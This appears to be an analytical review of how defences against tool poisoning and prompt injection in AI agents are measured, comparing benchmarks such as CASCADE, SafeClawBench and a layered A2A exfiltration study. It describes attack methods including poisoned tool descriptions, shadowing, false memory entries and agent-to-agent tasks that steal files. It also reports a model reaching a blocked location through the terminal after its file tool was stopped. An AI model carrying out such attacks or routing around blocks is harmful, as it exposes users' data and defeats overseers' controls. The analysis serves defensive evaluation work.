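| MINDGUARD | A tool-poisoning benchmark, seven model set-ups | 91.2% of attacks caught | 0.9% |
| Verified and vetted descriptions | More than 1,800 synthetic runs | Unsafe calls cut from up to 36% to 15% | 21.6% |
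| MCP-Guard | 5,258 samples | 96.01% accuracy for its classifier | Not reported |
| CASCADE | 5,000 texts | 94.77% of hostile texts flagged | 11.70% |

The results in this table can't be used to rank the controls, even to put MINDGUARD first, because each team chose its own attacks and models. The choice of model alone changed MCPShield's rate of wrong refusals by a factor of twelve. The error rates also have different denominators. MCPShield refuses whole servers, so one mistake can block all of a worker's email, whereas a scanner that wrongly blocks one call stops a single email.

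Accuracy is especially hard to interpret because it depends on the proportion of hostile samples in the test. Half the samples in MCP-Guard's test set were hostile. If ten of 100,000 daily calls were hostile, software that approved every call would be 99.99% accurate while stopping no attacks. Some defences aren't available to everyone. MINDGUARD, for example, needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an API doesn't have.

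### Two figures traced to their sources

Siameh and colleagues claim in their abstract that successful exploits fell by up to 94%. According to Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, the corresponding table shows average reductions of 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3% for the three settings. The 94% may be the most favourable single case, which would make the two claims compatible, but a company that adopted one setting should expect it to stop about half of the exploits or fewer.

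Adopting all three probably wouldn't reach 94% either. Siameh and colleagues tested them one at a time. If their failures were unrelated, the share of exploits that got past all three would be

0.628 × 0.525 × 0.487 ≈ 16%,

a reduction of 84%. Overlapping failures, like those of Yang's two judges, would make it smaller.

Jamshidi and colleagues wrote harmless and hostile descriptions for the same tools. For example, one hostile version of "Search public data" added an instruction to prioritise detailed information about users. The attacks included tool poisoning, changes made after a tool was approved, and *shadowing*, in which one tool's description changes how the model interprets the others. They tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 with eight styles of prompt. Without a defence, up to 36% of trials ended in an unsafe call, and the full defence reduced this to 15%. Because 36% is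 the worst undefended result, the usual improvement may be smaller.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report from the same paper that the full defence had a false-positive rate of 21.6% and lowered task success from 93.5% to 78.4%, so about one in six of the tasks that agents could otherwise finish failed. The 21.6% and the 78.4% add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that every failed harmless task may have been recorded as a false positive. If so, some of those tasks would have failed even without the defence, and treating the false-positive rate and the drop in task success as separate effects would count the same failures twice.

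An earlier version of the paper listed 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0% as the three models' false-positive rates. These were the shares of harmless requests that the defence let through. The researchers have corrected the mistake, but anyone who copied the earlier figures may still be repeating them.

### An audit of CASCADE by its developers

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also had to correct mistakes. Their first preprint presented the results of CASCADE's rule engine as those of the whole system and ranked them against other defences. They corrected the results and withdrew the ranking in the second. For the latest version, they compared their description of CASCADE with the stored record of each decision and found further errors.

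- The rule engine they had tested alone was not the one inside the full system, so the difference between the two results doesn't show what the other stages add.
- A high risk score was supposed to block a text. In the version without a language model, this happened only among the first 48 texts, during a warm-up period that the description had left out.
- All 27 later blocks in that version came from a filter meant for servers' responses, which CASCADE had run on the first 100 characters of each input. It wrongly blocked 23 harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.
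- CASCADE compares each text with a set of reference examples, and 73% of those examples were also in the test. Among hostile texts without a standard wrapper, it flagged 92.41% of those that matched a reference example and 83.18% of the rest.

The wrappers were a larger problem. A rule that checked only whether a text's opening words matched one of four wrappers caught 72.84% of the hostile texts with no false alarms, while CASCADE's 93-pattern rule engine caught 61.05%. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the version of CASCADE without a language model flagged 85.84% of hostile texts and 21.13% of harmless ones. These results are probably closer to what a company would see than the headline figures, although the developers had also used these texts while building the system.

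The treatment of referrals, which changed CASCADE's false-positive rate so much, also changes which version looks best.

| Version | Hostile texts flagged | Hostile texts blocked | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless texts blocked | All texts referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | 61.05% | 61.05% | 6.05% | 6.05% | 0% |
| Full system without a language model | 94.77% | 0.80% | 11.70% | 1.51% | 68.5% |
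| Full system with a language model | 94.77% | 42.28% | 11.70% | 4.73% | 38.6% |

Both full systems catch more hostile texts than the rule engine, and the same number as each other, if a referral counts as a catch. If only a block counts, the rule engine catches the most and the system without a language model catches almost none. Reporting only flags would make the last two rows look identical, even though one leaves far more work for people. The language model took about 2.5 seconds per text and changed no flags, because the software did not act on its recommendations to clear a text.

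These faults don't necessarily make CASCADE worse than the other six defences. Its developers published the records that exposed them, and systems without published records could have similar faults. CASCADE's developers now recommend that researchers publish a system's individual decisions, report how often it refers cases to people, and test a trivial rule that reads only the wrapper.

A common test would help more, but general standards don't supply one. In 2025, Errico and colleagues found that the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, did not specifically address the risks of agents calling tools. They also found no specific controls for monitoring such calls in the international standards ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes tool poisoning in its top ten for MCP, but testers still have to write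 the attacks themselves. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş wrote ten hostile texts based on the categories in another OWASP list, and the full CASCADE system flagged five, though ten texts written by someone else could easily have given a different score.

### What a model agrees to and what it does

Researchers also disagree about when an attack has succeeded. A misled support agent might write that it will email the customer table and then fail to call the email tool. Or it might send the table and then write a refusal. A score based on the agent's words would get both cases wrong.

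Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 attack tasks for *SafeClawBench*, including hostile text in documents and tool results, false entries in the agent's memory, and ambiguous requests. They ran each task on five models with four sets of instructions, a total of 12,000 combinations, and applied three measures separately.

1. **Compliance.** The model answers a prompt that describes tools it can't actually use, and a second model judges whether the answer accepts the attacker's goal.
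2. **Evidence.** An audit searches the answers that failed the first check for signs of harm, such as a planted secret or a commitment to a forbidden action.
3. **Effect.** In a separate run, the model has working tools in a sandbox, and fixed code checks whether files, emails, records or memory changed in a harmful way.

Each row below covers 3,000 runs.

| Added instructions | Complied in words | Evidence of harm in the answer | Harm in the sandbox |
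|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 504 | 124 |
| Short reminder | 445 | 176 | 76 |
| Layered rules | 272 | 119 | 76 |
| Long rules | 277 | 160 | 71 |

The layered rules did much better than the short reminder on compliance, but the two did equally well in the sandbox. A company that chose its instructions by compliance alone would add a lot of text to every prompt and, on this evidence, prevent no additional harm.

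Tian and colleagues then matched the compliance and sandbox results for each task, model and set of instructions.

| | Harm in the sandbox | No harm in the sandbox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied in words | 56 | 1,778 | 1,834 |
| Did not comply in words | 291 | 9,875 | 10,166 |
| Total | 347 | 11,653 | 12,000 |

Of the 347 harmful runs, 291 (84%) had passed the compliance check. That is about what chance would produce, since 85% of all runs passed it. Harm occurred in 3.1% of the runs that failed the check because the model had complied in words, and in 2.9% of those that passed. In the pooled data, then, the model's words were almost no help in predicting which runs would end in harm.

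The two measures came from separate model calls with different prompts and tools, so some disagreement is unsurprising. With no added instructions, though, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate on both measures (9.0% compliance and 0.5% sandbox harm), and Kimi K2.5 had the highest (44.2% and 11.3%). Tian and colleagues tested only instructions to the model, not access tokens, sandboxes or policy rules. They also warn against reading the figures as rates of real incidents.

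### Who stopped the attack

When an attack on an agent fails, either the model or the software around it may have stopped it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) distinguished between the two by recording everything that passed between an agent and its model. An attacking agent sent the target a task through A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other work. The task was meant to make the target install a program that would send secret files to the attacker.

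Han tried three versions of the attack on 15 combinations of agent software and model, 20 times each.

| Outcome | Attacks, of 900 | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 (50.11%) | The model |
| The model began and then stopped by itself | 124 (13.78%) | The model |
| The model complied, but the agent software blocked the action | 82 (9.11%) | The software |
| The attacker obtained the files | 243 (27.00%) | Nothing |

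Of the 657 failed attacks, the model stopped 575 and the software stopped 82. The software therefore blocked 25% of the 325 attacks with which the model had fully complied. An ordinary study would report only the overall attack success rate of 27%, and a vendor might credit its software with stopping the other 73%.

The results behind the average vary widely. One of the three attacks gives the model a broken script to repair. The model kimi-k2.7-code complied every time in the agent OpenClaw, but the attack never succeeded because OpenClaw blocked the action. In Claude Code, the same attack on the same model succeeded every time. An attack can therefore have a success rate of zero even when it fools the model in every run, and replacing the agent software would then remove the protection.

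Many blocks failed because the model found another way to do the same thing. For example, after the agent Hermes blocked its file tool from writing to a protected location, the model wrote there through the terminal. This is the practical reason to test whether every route to an action passes through a control.

Han also noticed that Hermes adds a warning to messages from other agents, telling the model to treat them as untrusted. For one model and attack, none of 20 attempts succeeded with the warning, and 60% succeeded after Han replaced it. But the replacement described the message as "routine", so the test both removed a warning and added reassurance. Adding warnings to tool descriptions reduced attack success from 95% to zero, and adding them to stored memories reduced it from 35% to zero.

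These are striking results for a measure that takes so little effort, but each rests on 20 attempts, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of 14%. Han chose the combination because it had shown the largest difference between agents. The study also included no ordinary tasks, so it is unknown how often a warning on every tool would make an agent refuse legitimate requests.

Researchers need to run the same attack with the control off before they can credit the control with stopping it. This comparison reveals little if the model refuses anyway, as the Claude models nearly always did in the test that Anthropic commissioned. Scripted calls like Liu's avoid this problem, but they don't show how often a real agent would make the call.

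### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker uses text written without reference to the defence, while an adaptive attacker learns how the defence works and revises the text after studying the result of each attempt, perhaps hundreds of times. Real attackers can do this whenever they can retry without penalty, for example by opening another support ticket.

Even without learning anything, persistence helps. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

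1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A detector that misses 1% of attacks has a 63% chance of missing at least one attack out of 100. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts to reach the same chance of success.

Repeated attempts are much less useful against a control that doesn't depend on wording. If the warehouse server correctly refuses every request outside the token's scope, sending more of them won't help. An adaptive attacker has to look for a gap, such as a consent page that a busy worker will approve or a tool that bypasses the monitor. Adaptive testers should therefore vary the text when testing a scanner, but look for other routes when testing a token or a sandbox.

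Adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that had stopped nearly every fixed attack, but most of the results for agents' tool use come from fixed attacks. Han kept each attack's procedure constant so that the runs would be comparable, and concedes that a real attacker could change it in response to the target. Jamshidi and colleagues searched for stronger attacks, with up to 50 attempts for each task and model. But they altered the user's prompt, which the attacker in their study doesn't control, and they were trying to make the model choose the malicious tool rather than to get past the defence.

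Adaptive tests can also be too weak. For example, the search against PACE covered only 30 targets. An adaptive attack's failure against a defended agent is evidence that the defense works only if the attack succeeds against the undefended agent.

### The best evidence for each control

The table lists the most informative result for each control. It separates records from labels, and model judges from fixed rules, because the evidence for them differs so much. A dash means the study in that row gives no field evidence.

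| Control | Best evidence | Attacker | Cost to harmless work | Field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped authentication | ACLE-MCP blocked all six kinds of misused authority; a plain token check blocked none | Fixed scripts | No harmless task refused | Zhou and colleagues measured use and flaws, but not thefts |
| Action records | Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder detected every change to its log | Fixed scripts | 48 microseconds per event | – |
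| Data labels | Palumbo and colleagues' policy cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.2% | One stock attack | Completed tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | – |
| Sandboxing | Harmful runs fell from 12 of 36 to 0 of 36 for Singh and Srinivasa | Fixed attacks | 12 of 24 harmless runs failed | Anthropic measured fewer permission prompts, but not thefts |
| Policy rules | Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% | Benchmark attacks | Completed tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3% | – |
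| Model judges | Codex's judge cut attack success from 19.03% to 5.83% | 72 set scenarios | In another test, 0.9% of requests that users had approved | OpenAI counted 7 refusals in 10,000 actions |
| Central governance | VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable servers | Careless developers | No harmless server flagged | Microsoft reports fewer unapproved servers, without figures |

The evidence for data labels and policy rules is the most complete because researchers measured attacks and ordinary work with the same agent, though both results come from the older GPT-4o. Governance has the weakest evidence of reducing harm. Finding a flaw before approval is useful, but nobody has shown how many thefts it prevents.

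Small samples matter less for authentication and sandboxing than for judges and scanners. An operating system that blocks access to a key file does so regardless of the text in a ticket, so most of the uncertainty is about whether someone set the limits correctly and covered every route of access. That is much easier to check than a model's behaviour. Judges and scanners stop an attack only with some probability, which has to be measured against realistic attacks.

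### Counting thefts in the field

None of the field evidence in the table compares theft rates with and without a control. Lists of incidents can't provide those rates. Errico and colleagues cite a bug in Asana's MCP service that exposed data across customers, a flaw that let hidden prompts extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the altered Postmark server. These cases show that the dangers are real, but the list doesn't include how many agents were running or how many thefts went unnoticed.

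Better controls can make a company look less safe. A company that keeps complete records of its agents' actions will discover thefts it would otherwise miss, so its incident count may rise after it starts keeping them.

Rare events also require a very large comparison. Suppose that without a control, 10 in every million tasks end in a theft, and the control halves this to 5. A standard approximation for the number of tasks needed in each group, in millions, is

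*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 + 5) / (10 − 5)² ≈ 4.7.

The first two numbers are conventional values that limit false findings to 5% and give the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At 100,000 calls a day and ten calls per task, the support company handles 10,000 tasks a day. If it gave half its agents the control, it would take more than two and a half years to reach 4.7 million tasks in each group, and by then it would have replaced the model several times. The makers of widely used agents could collect that many tasks far sooner, if they could tell which ones ended in a theft.
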